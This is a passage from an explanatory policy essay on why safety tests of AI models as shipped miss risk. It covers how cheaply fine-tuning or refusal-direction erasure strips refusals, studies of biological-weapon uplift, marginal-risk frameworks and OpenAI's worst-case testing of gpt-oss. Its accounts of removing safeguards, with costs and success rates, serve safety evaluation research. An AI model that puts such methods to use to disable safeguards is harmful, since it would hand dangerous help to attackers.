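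The formula leaves out how likely anyone is to make the worst version. This matters less for released weights, because one person can pay for the change and publish the result for everyone else, as hobbyists did with Llama 2. The formula also treats costs as fixed, but in practice they fall. A change that is too expensive on the day of release may be affordable a year later, when the developer can no longer recall the weights.

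Some advantages can't be bought. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe "asset gain", in which a government, for example, might combine a model with classified data or military hardware that the developer's testers could never obtain. They report that developers increasingly frame their tests around a particular attacker, asking "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" This is close to asking about *R_b* for a realistic *b*, with a deadline added. Even then, Goemans and colleagues doubt that a developer can foresee everything people will get out of a model.

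With hosted fine-tuning, the provider helps determine which versions of a model an attacker can reach. If a filter rejects a training file, the attacker can't obtain the model that file would have produced, however much they are willing to pay. OpenAI's stricter screening in late 2023 lowered the risk from GPT-4 in this way, but the risk stayed above *R*₀ because training data with no harmful content could still weaken the model's refusals.

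### Two hundred questions without a violation

The experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how far apart *R*₀ and *R_b* can be, if the share of forbidden answers stands in for harm. The 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat gave forbidden answers to none of their 200 test questions. Suppose that its true rate on questions of this kind is *p*. The chance of drawing 200 questions at random and seeing no violation is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

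$$(1-p)^{200} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.0149$$

A tester could therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below about 1.5 per cent. The questions came from a collection that included roughly 2,700 written by GPT-4 on the three subjects tested. If so, the shipped model would have given forbidden answers to at most about 40 of those 2,700.

After training on 100 examples, the same model gave forbidden answers to 99.5 per cent of the same questions, and the same kind of calculation gives a lower bound of about 97.6 per cent. The training took at most one GPU hour, which costs $1.50 at the rate that Gade and colleagues used. A budget of $1.50 was therefore enough to raise the rate of forbidden answers from below 2 per cent to above 97 per cent.

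A longer test would not have closed this gap. If the testers had asked 2,000 questions and again seen no violation, the upper bound on the shipped model's violation rate would have fallen to 0.15 per cent, but the altered model would have behaved exactly as before. The bound accounts for chance in the choice of questions, but not for changes to the model.

Testing a model as shipped also doesn't cover a change in the questions. In Chinese and French, the shipped model gave forbidden answers to about 38 of the 200 questions. A tester going by the English result would have expected three at most. Some of what critics attribute to fine-tuning is therefore an older problem, which is that a test only covers questions like the ones in it.

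The argument depends little on how often the model refuses prompts as shipped. In a 2024 revision, Lermen and colleagues raised their figure for the original 70-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on RefusalBench from 78.9 to 95 per cent, which supports the suspicion that the first count had missed some refusals. The correction made Meta's model look considerably safer as shipped, but the altered model refused fewer than 1 per cent of the prompts by either count, so the estimate of what an attacker could obtain hardly changed.

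Most people who use a chat model never retrain it, so tests of the model as shipped indicate what they are likely to get from it. The argument is against using those tests to justify a release when the worry is about someone willing to spend an hour and a few dollars retraining the model.

### Refusals and dangerous capabilities

The third step of the argument holds for refusals, so the argument applies fully to safeguard evaluations of the shipped model. It applies less to dangerous-capability evaluations, because most of a model's abilities survive fine-tuning. In Yang's experiment, the 13-billion-weight model scored 54.6 on MMLU before the attack and 54.5 after it. If testers establish that a model can carry out a harmful task, that finding will still hold after someone removes the model's refusals.

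A finding that the model *cannot* do the task is less reliable. It can be wrong if the testers leave the refusals in place and mistake refusal for inability. A model that refuses to look for weaknesses in a computer network will get a low score for hacking even if it could find them, and fine-tuning will then reveal the skill that the test missed. The testers can avoid this mistake by removing the refusals before testing.

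Fine-tuning could instead add a skill that the model lacked when the testers examined it. Removing the refusals does not help here, because the testers would have to guess what other people will later teach the model, and with what data.

The critics described the effect differently. Henderson and colleagues wrote that their fine-tuning "does not add new undesirable behaviors" but uncovers ones that were already there. They pointed out that the retrained models answered requests about bombs and malware, though the training had not covered those tasks. Gade and colleagues expected that someone who trained Llama 2 specifically for deception or harassment could make it much better at them, but they had not tried this. The evidence of 2023 supports Henderson's account for the attacks people had carried out, since ten or a hundred examples are too few to teach a model much. But none of these teams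 tested what an attacker could do with thousands of good examples on a specialised subject.

Goemans and colleagues call it a mitigation failure when a developer knows about a dangerous ability but finds it harder to contain, and an elicitation failure when the developer finds it harder to uncover the ability. The 2023 attacks were clear mitigation failures, since they disabled the developer's main safeguard. They are indirect evidence about elicitation failures, because they showed that outsiders could retrain large models for very little money, but not that this gave the models dangerous new skills.

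### What the 2023 proposals had already allowed for

Not everyone who proposed testing before release assumed that models stay fixed. Five months before the attacks, Shevlane and colleagues had already made most of the critics' case against as-shipped evaluation. They recommended that testers for extreme risks bring out hidden abilities, for example by fine-tuning. They also recommended testing at several points during development, because results from the end of a long process "will likely fail to convey relevant information about the base model", especially after safety training.

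Their rule of thumb for calling a model highly dangerous supports the same argument. The rule assumes misuse, so a developer who applies it does not treat a model as less dangerous because it refuses requests. Refusals matter only later, when the developer chooses controls against misuse, and the fine-tuning attacks apply to that step.

Shevlane and colleagues also listed features of a deployment that affect its risk, including whether "users or developers" can fine-tune the model. They warned that people might trust test results too much, and called evaluation necessary but not sufficient. They gave the example of GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers found that it reasoned much better when prompted to work through a problem in steps.

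Their scheme was weakest for models whose weights had been released. They wanted new tests whenever an update could increase the risk, but the updates they described were the developer's own, such as further training on user data or access to more tools. They also proposed continuous review, in which the developer could adjust or end a deployment at any time. A developer can do this with a model that runs on its own machines, but not with downloaded copies.

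The licensing standards proposed by Anderljung's group already covered deliberate attacks on a model's refusals, and a licensing body could read that as including fine-tuning. Under that reading, Llama 2-Chat would have failed on that point, since fine-tuning away its refusals took only an hour of computing. The critics had a stronger case against the White House pledge and the senators' outline, which promised testing without specifying whether anyone would alter the model first.

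### Abilities that people add after training

Anderljung's group had also briefly discussed "post-deployment enhancements", ways of improving a model once it is in use. In December 2023, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, by Davidson, Denain and colleagues, reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training. These included new tools, better prompts and fine-tuning, and the paper estimated how much each one improved performance.

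Because the techniques improve different tasks, the researchers converted each gain into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Suppose that a model trained with compute *C* reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and that a model without it would need compute *C*′ to reach the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

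Toolformer is one of their examples. Its developers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The model then did better than GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. The table gives some of their other estimates.

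| Technique | Gain on the tests where it helps | One-time training cost, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use several tools (Toolformer) | More than 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning to use a web browser (WebGPT) | More than 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times |
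| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger one's explanations | About 10 | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 | None | 10 times |
| Software that runs the model as an agent | More than 10 | None | About 80 times |

Most of the techniques they could measure were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. They put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million. If the same shares held for a model of that size,

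$$0.01\% \times \$50\text{ million} = \$5{,}000, \qquad 1\% \times \$50\text{ million} = \$500{,}000$$

These sums are far larger than the $245 that Zhan's team needed to remove GPT-4's refusals, but many companies and criminal groups could afford the lower one. In the formula, the risk from missing refusals reaches its maximum at a very small *b*, while the risk from added skill may keep rising as the budget grows.

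Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, often had only enough published data for a lower bound, and say they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. The tests covered mathematics, programming and general knowledge, not weapons or fraud. A gain of 20 on arithmetic doesn't make a model 20 times better at everything, since a calculator doesn't help with writing essays. The review does show that others can later get much better performance from a model than it scored on the day of release, and that more people can afford to do this than to train a new model.

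The paper suggests that developers keep a "safety buffer" by starting protective measures before a model reaches the level considered dangerous. If models become dangerous at the ability that comes with five units of training compute, and later improvements are worth a fivefold increase in compute, a developer would start taking precautions at one unit. The right factor is hard to choose because people can combine techniques, and nobody knew how large the combined gains could become. On two mathematics tests, carefully cleaned training data alone was worth more than a 67-fold increase in training compute, and cleaned data together with a vote among many answers was worth more than a 2,000-fold increase.

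Several of these techniques do not change the weights, so a developer cannot prevent them by keeping the weights private. Anyone with ordinary access to a hosted model can prompt it differently or build software around it. Goemans and colleagues cite a complex system that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in autumn 2025. They also report that Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, matched the much stronger o3-mini when users gave it more computing for each answer. The formula should therefore cover every change to how a model is used, as well as changes to its weights. As-shipped evaluation is then inadequate for hosted models too, even those that customers cannot fine-tune.

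### Three conclusions and the evidence for them

People drew conclusions of different strengths from these findings. The mildest is that developers should test altered versions of a model as well as the original. Both Palisade teams recommended this, and Qi and colleagues wanted providers to test every fine-tuned model and withhold any that failed. The evidence strongly supports testing altered versions, because the alteration is cheap and changes the results enormously. A developer who skips the test saves a few dollars but doesn't learn how easily the refusals can be removed.

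Testing altered versions still gives only a lower bound on *R_b*, because testers can try only a handful of changes and *R_b* is the maximum over all of them. For refusals this hardly matters, since once one altered version answers 99.5 per cent of harmful questions, no other version can answer many more. For dangerous skills, *R_b* may be well above the measured value, because a better-trained version might succeed at a task the tested version failed. The recommendation is therefore nearly sufficient for safeguard evaluations but only an improvement for dangerous-capability evaluations.

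A stronger conclusion is that developers should not release the weights of dangerous models. Lermen and colleagues held this view when they announced their experiment on a 70-billion-weight model. In the revised paper, they ask developers to weigh the benefits of public access against the risks. Yang and colleagues, who had run almost the same experiment, support publishing weights. They want developers to filter harmful text out of the training data and find safeguards that are harder to remove. They also argue that discussing the attack openly helps people defend against it, and that attackers could otherwise use it in secret.

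The experiments support the stronger conclusion only for a model that would do serious damage without its refusals. If anyone can remove those refusals for a few dollars, publishing the model amounts to publishing the damaging version. But the experiments did not show that any 2023 model was that dangerous, because they measured what the models would write, not how much it would help a criminal. Lermen and colleagues accept that the models then available had limited potential for misuse, and were concerned about models they thought might arrive within a few years. Someone could therefore agree that refusals are easy to remove and still favour releasing Llama 2, as many did.

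None of the critics quoted here went as far as saying that regulation should not rest on tests of models at all. Henderson and colleagues came closest when they advised policymakers to focus less on whether a model is open or closed and more on how people use it, on sharing information and on reducing risks. They also wanted providers to warn customers that fine-tuning may remove a model's refusals, and to share the tools for restoring them. Goemans and colleagues argue that rules about models become less effective as more progress comes from outside the model. They would add rules for the systems people build with models, the companies that provide them, AI agents and cloud computing, and they want society to become better at absorbing harm.

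The best argument that testing a model as shipped shows little would hold even if nobody could fine-tune the model. Whether an answer does harm often depends on who receives it and why. A list of a company's employees and their job titles is as useful to a fraudster as to a recruiter, and a tester who sees only the list cannot tell which of them asked for it. On this view, safety is a property of the situation rather than the model, so even a model that could not be altered could not be certified safe. Shevlane and colleagues accept part of this argument when they name factors outside the AI system as a limit on what evaluation can detect.

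There are two good replies. First, context matters more in some cases than in others. Very few people have a legitimate use for a working nerve agent recipe, so a model's ability to supply one is informative whoever is asking. Second, the alternative has practical problems. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so those companies are easy to find and inspect. The people who might misuse a downloaded copy are numerous and mostly anonymous, and Qi and colleagues admit that enforcing a licence against them can be difficult.

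Goemans and colleagues want other forms of regulation to complement tests of models, not replace them, and they concede that some of those forms may face insurmountable obstacles. The experiments of 2023 fit that position better than the sweeping claim that regulators learn little from testing a model as shipped. Researchers discovered by testing models that refusals were easy to remove, and a regulator would need more such tests to find out which altered models can do serious harm.

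## How much harm a model can do once it stops refusing

The fine-tuning experiments of 2023 measured how many harmful requests a model would answer, but not what anyone could do with the answers. Qi and colleagues called their measure of harm "somewhat conceptual". A model can comply with a harmful request and still give an answer that is wrong, too vague to use, or no better than the first page of search results. The test sets also mixed very different harms, from payday-loan emails to bomb-making.

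Most attempts to measure the danger more directly have concerned biological weapons. A single successful attack could kill a great many people, and some researchers suspect that a lack of expertise has held attackers back. If so, a chatbot that explains science to anyone who asks could remove an obstacle.

### A hackathon with two versions of Llama 2

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (October 2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues reported on a hackathon at MIT where seventeen people, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, played terrorists who wanted to obtain a virus that had caused a historical pandemic. The researchers chose a virus to which people today have considerable immunity, so a real release would be unlikely to cause a severe pandemic.

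Participants questioned two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and could search the web for papers the models suggested. The "Base" version was Meta's chat model. The "Spicy" version started as a hobbyist model whose fine-tuning, which cost about $200, had undone Meta's safety training. The researchers then trained it further on virology papers for about $20.

Participants were told to make their malicious purpose obvious. The researchers wanted to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards, and reasoned that even Llama 2 would refuse someone who announced a plan for mass murder. Eleven of the 17 participants followed this instruction closely.

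Base almost always refused them, and after one refusal it often refused later questions that sounded less harmful. Spicy nearly always tried to help, sometimes after a remark about ethics. The team then checked the conversations against a private list of the information a person would need. No participant gathered all of it in the one to three hours available, though one came close. Invented references and other errors wasted much of their time. When the researchers questioned Spicy themselves, they could get everything on the list in under an hour, but they already knew what to ask and which answers to ignore.

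Gopal and colleagues wrote that the models of 2023 had arguably not reached the point where open release does more harm than good. They predicted that future models would reach it, and that releasing the weights would then spread dangerous abilities however good the original safeguards were. They wanted the law to make developers who release weights liable for catastrophes and require them to insure against the risk. The hackathon supports their claim about safeguards, but their prediction about future abilities is an extrapolation from a model that nobody in the experiment used successfully.

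### The missing internet-only group

*Propaganda or Science*, a critical essay on the evidence about open models and bioterrorism, objected that the hackathon had no group using only the internet. The researchers had built their checklist from published sources, so experts could evidently find the information without a chatbot. The experiment could not show how much of it a novice would have found by searching.

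The essay also considers whether missing information is what stops people from making such weapons. If nearly all the difficulty lies in materials, equipment or laboratory work, a model that supplies the information adds little danger. The hackathon compared a model that refused with one that didn't, so it didn't test this point or compare either model with a search engine.

The researchers had anticipated part of the criticism, and say in the paper that they don't claim models provide information people couldn't get elsewhere. They argue that models make complex subjects quicker to understand, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks feasible. *Propaganda or Science* replies that someone could have said the same about search engines when they replaced printed journals, and that few people would have banned search engines for that reason. The essay adds that an experiment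 with Llama 2 does little to support the argument if it is really about future models.

A co-author of the hackathon paper, who posts on the forum LessWrong as "a g", accepted that the paper does not really answer whether open models were more dangerous than internet search. The team had discussed adding a search-only group and decided against it. But the co-author maintained that the conclusion about future models still held, because a capable model can act as a cheap expert and, unlike a textbook, answer follow-up questions.

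The comparison with a tutor is reasonable. It implies that models are more dangerous, but also that refusals matter less, because much of what a novice needs to learn is ordinary biology, which a closed model with its refusals intact will teach to any student. Fine-tuning adds only the help the original model would have withheld.

### Two controlled studies in early 2024

Unlike the hackathon, two studies published in early 2024 included groups that had only the internet. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 12 teams of three each plan an attack in one of four fictional scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a language model. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours.

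Experts in biology and security then scored each plan from 1 to 9. The overall score, *V*, combined the score for biological feasibility, *B*, with the score for operational feasibility, *O*, as a geometric mean:

$$V = \sqrt{B \times O}$$

The geometric mean penalises a plan that is good in only one respect. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a geometric mean of about 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88. The penalty makes sense because an attacker with a clever delivery plan but no working weapon has achieved very little.

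Plans made with a language model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for plans made without one. If the models had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about 64 per cent of the time (p = 0.64). Every plan had serious flaws. The four internet-only teams' scores ranged from 2.99 to 4.32, so who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a chatbot.

The RAND result is weak evidence about models without refusals, because the study tested models that still refused requests. One of the two refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to searching the web. Mouton and colleagues later added a team skilled at getting round refusals, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. Judging from its conversation logs, the team seemed to owe its success to careful reading of scientific papers rather than to the model. Its plan also didn't go through the formal review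 that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

The second study, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), came closer to testing a model with its refusals removed. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave all of them internet access and half of each group GPT-4 as well. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Graders scored the written answers to five tasks without knowing who had used the model.

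Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift", and neither increase was statistically significant. The biologists may have gained more because their version of the model didn't refuse, or because they were better at using its answers. The study can't separate these explanations, since no biologist used the ordinary GPT-4.

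OpenAI acknowledged that its study, with 100 participants, could detect only very large effects. Sessions lasted at most five hours, and GPT-4 could not browse the web or run code. OpenAI was also evaluating its own product, although outside specialists wrote the tasks and graded the answers. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither study was conclusive and that both were more useful as guides to better experiments.

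### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Both studies measured only written answers and plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people with practical laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together modelled the making of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants received safety training but no scientific instruction.

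The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models managed it, or 5.2 per cent, as did five of the 76 with only the internet, or 6.6 per cent. The ratio of the two rates is

$$\frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to a quarter, and also with models more than doubling it. If two more people in the model group had succeeded, that group would have come out ahead.

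Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which for this group would have meant a rise from 6.6 to about 12.3 per cent.

On other measures, people who had models did better than those who didn't. They were ahead on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of them reached each intermediate step the researchers tracked, except for one of the 22. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with models and 55.3 per cent without. An analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight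 than the main result.

The models had done very well on written biology tests, yet participants lost confidence in them over the eight weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. The same problem could limit the harm from a model that has stopped refusing, since people who cannot recognise its bad answers gain less from using it.

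The table sets the four studies side by side.

| Study | Participants | Comparison | Safeguards on the model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | 17 people | Llama 2 with and without refusals | Removed in one version | Nobody found all the information |
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams in the main test | Model plus internet, or internet only | In place | Plans 0.22 points lower with a model (out of 9) |
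| OpenAI | 100 people | GPT-4 plus internet, or internet only | Refusals removed for biologists | Accuracy 0.88 points higher for biologists, 0.25 for students (out of 10) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people | Several models plus internet, or internet only | Safety classifiers off | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |

None of the three studies with an internet-only group tested a model fine-tuned to be better at biology. Hong's team switched off the safety classifiers, which are separate filters that check a conversation for dangerous content, but this does not retrain the model. Hong's participants were also novices working alone. A trained biologist might gain more, as the biologists in OpenAI's study did.

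The trial's models are out of date as well. The team published its paper 180 days after the last session, and developers had released new models during the trial. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 practitioners about the difficulties of such trials. They describe remedies such as shared libraries of tasks, which could spare each team from designing its own. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst-case estimate. OpenAI tried to obtain such an estimate for its own open model by fine-tuning it.

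### Marginal risk

Studies use internet-only groups to measure marginal risk, the harm that a model adds to what people could already do. Anderljung and colleagues applied a similar test in 2023. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) centres its method for assessing models with released weights on marginal risk, comparing them with closed models and with older technology such as web search.

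The idea fits into the formula for release risk, although Kapoor's group did not write it this way. If *E_b* is the harm that people with budget *b* could do without the model, the marginal risk is the release risk minus that amount:

$$M_b = R_b(\theta) - E_b$$

The fine-tuning experiments showed that removing refusals takes a very small *b*, but they did not measure *E_b*. Two models that answer every request for a phishing email have the same refusal rate on those requests, but one might add little to the fraud that criminals already commit with templates, while the other might let one person run a fraud that used to need ten.

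*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a record of a meeting on open models, lists the six steps of the method. An assessor has to:

1. specify the threat, including who the attacker is;
2. establish how large the risk is without open models;
3. establish what defences already exist;
4. produce evidence of the added risk;
5. judge how hard it would be to defend against;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

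The attacks of 2023 are mostly relevant to the fifth step, because they showed that refusals are not a defence once the weights are public. They contributed almost nothing to the second step.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation, cyber attacks and biological weapons, and found that most earlier studies had not clearly assessed the marginal risk of open models. This finding concerned the quality of the evidence, and they did not conclude that open models were safe. Peter Henderson, a co-author, had also worked on Qi's fine-tuning attacks. The view that refusals are easy to remove is compatible with the view that nobody has shown how much harm follows.

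For Llama 2, the evidence suggests that the marginal risk in biology was small. In an OpenAI study, a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse gave biologists a gain too small to distinguish from chance, and GPT-4 was a much stronger model than Llama 2. The study could have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't show that the risk was zero.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Critics of the marginal-risk approach object that it compares a model with the alternatives available on the day of the assessment, although people can keep using released weights for as long as copies exist. Kapoor and colleagues themselves call the release of weights irreversible. A developer can ask websites to stop distributing a model but cannot delete the copies people already have.

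Both terms in the formula change after release. *R_b* can grow as fine-tuning gets cheaper and people connect the model to better tools. *E_b* can also grow as other models and technologies appear, which reduces the older release's marginal risk. An old model may therefore matter less over time, and Llama 2 probably does. The danger is that a released model turns out to be more useful to attackers than its assessment suggested.

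*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the marginal-risk approach but agrees that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm will follow. Its example is DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason step by step. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get past the safeguards. The framework recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new evaluation. New tests after release could warn governments and help defenders prepare, though they would not remove the model from circulation.

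A series of small increases presents another problem. Suppose that each of ten successive releases raises the possible harm by 5 per cent over what people could do before it. Each assessor could reasonably call the marginal risk low, but because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next, the total rises by 63 per cent:

$$1.05^{10} \approx 1.63$$

An assessor could avoid this by also comparing each model with a baseline from a fixed time, such as the year before the first release. That would show the accumulated change, but not which developer could have prevented it.

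Supporters of open models can answer that uncertainty about the future would count against almost any useful technology. In the discussion below *Propaganda or Science*, one commenter who favours open models expected AI to become helpful for making weapons, as for most things, but pointed out that electric lighting and paper are helpful too. The commenter would change their mind if shown evidence that AI is more useful for weapons than for work in general. Withholding weights also has drawbacks. Kapoor and colleagues list privacy, competition and independent research among the benefits of open models, and most of the fine-tuning experiments on refusals needed released weights.

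The objection has become more important as models have improved. In June 2025 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level for biology in its safety framework (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards are sufficient. These are a developer's forecasts and policy, not measurements of harm, but they show that by mid-2025 a leading company was planning for abilities that Gopal's team had described as a future problem.

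The harm an open release could do depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Once open models reach a dangerous ability that closed models already have, anyone can soon obtain a version without refusals. Until then, governments and companies have time to learn from the closed models and strengthen other defences, such as checks on orders for dangerous materials.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* decides how much scrutiny a release needs by comparing the model with the best closed ones. Models that exceed them would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. This is sensible while the best closed models are fairly harmless. Once they are dangerous, a model somewhat behind them may be dangerous too, so its position relative to them is a poor guide to how much testing it needs.

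Comparing an open model with a closed one on ability alone can also mislead. Under the framework, an open model adds minimal risk when its abilities are already easy to get elsewhere at low cost. But a closed model may have the same knowledge of biology and refuse to share it, with filters and account bans as further obstacles. The fair baseline is what an attacker could get from the closed model with those safeguards working, including anything obtained by getting past them. Measured against that baseline, an open model can add risk even if it has no abilities the closed model lacks.

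Refusals may also control less of the danger over time. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the line between language models and biological design tools is starting to blur. Richard Moulange, a researcher at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, expects people to send biology questions to AI agents that run several specialised tools and explain the results. Most of those tools are already open source and lack safeguards. An assessment would then have to cover both the model's own answers and the tools people can connect to it, which Hong's trial did not test.

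## Testing modified versions and building safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Researchers and developers have responded to the argument against as-shipped evaluation in two technical ways. One is to modify a model before release, as an attacker would, and test the result. If done well, this answers the objection that safety tests measure only the version the developer ships. The other is to build safeguards that outsiders can't easily remove by retraining the model, which would answer the objection that the tested property doesn't survive modification.

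Shevlane and colleagues recommended fine-tuning as part of evaluation in May 2023, but developers of open models were slow to take this up, at least in public. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that Meta's red teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly included no attacks that changed the models. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (July 2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, reviewed the disclosures of three leading developers. Meta said it had assessed its Llama models for chemical, biological and nuclear threats, but gave no methods or results. Alibaba had published a brief test of how often Qwen 2.5 complied with requests about subjects such as crime and privacy. DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations. As far as Dombrowski's team could tell, none of the three had removed a model's safeguards before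 testing it, though they may have run tests they didn't publish.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, a reasoning model in two sizes. The larger has about 117 billion weights and fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that after such a release it cannot add safeguards or revoke access. It therefore wants testing to cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model", including fine-tuning.

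Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI did this with the larger model. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The attacker could do a lot of extra training but couldn't build a model of the same quality from scratch.

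The team first removed the model's refusals, using reinforcement learning that rewarded answers complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero without much loss of general ability. OpenAI had already made similar versions of some closed models for testing.

The team then tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, it trained the model to answer specialist questions, find mistakes in laboratory procedures and use a web browser. For hacking, it used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text.

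OpenAI wanted to know whether either version reached the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful additional help in creating a known biological threat. To assess marginal risk, OpenAI also compared the altered model with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse. The company had already judged o3 to be below High.

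One biology test shows how much testing a model only as shipped can miss. It requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20 per cent. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the extra training it scored higher than the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and giving the model a browser. This suggests that testers who take only those two steps will find much of what a model can do, at least if it has already had as much reinforcement learning as gpt-oss.

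The altered model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

Training for hacking achieved much less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but the increase could have been due to chance. In simulated networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. The trained model didn't try to use its browser in 74 per cent of attempts, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4 per cent. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses,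 such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early.

OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that neither version reached the High level. The conclusion contributed to the company's decision to release the model.

The study compared a retrained gpt-oss with other open models that it had not retrained, so it underestimated what an attacker could get from those models. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it probably was, which strengthens the finding that the release added little risk.

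The comparison also depended on its timing. DeepSeek R1-0528 was the main open rival at the start, and SecureBio found that the altered gpt-oss generally outperformed it. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking were released during the work, and they came close enough that OpenAI concluded its model would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Other companies' releases had raised the baseline for OpenAI's decision. If those companies had not tested their own models without safeguards, nobody had checked whether the new baseline was acceptable. Wallace and colleagues recognise this danger and want developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of small steps leads to a dangerous model.

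### Measuring what refusals hide

OpenAI used its own training system and private data, which few other groups have. FAR.AI, the organisation behind several of the 2023 attacks on GPT-4, has published free software for a simpler version of the test. Dombrowski and colleagues define the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They estimate that ability by multiplying two measurements:

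$$E = A \times C$$

*A* is the model's accuracy on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless in themselves but test knowledge close to dangerous knowledge. *C* is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The software calculates *A* from the probabilities the model assigns to the four options, so it gets an answer even from a model that would otherwise refuse.

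The software can remove safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples or by erasing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. Dombrowski's team ran the software on Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55 per cent in the smallest model to about 85 per cent in the largest, and removing safeguards barely changed it. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5 per cent of the dangerous requests, while the altered models answered up to 95 per cent.

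Suppose that the smallest and largest models both go from 5 to 95 per cent. Their scores as shipped would be

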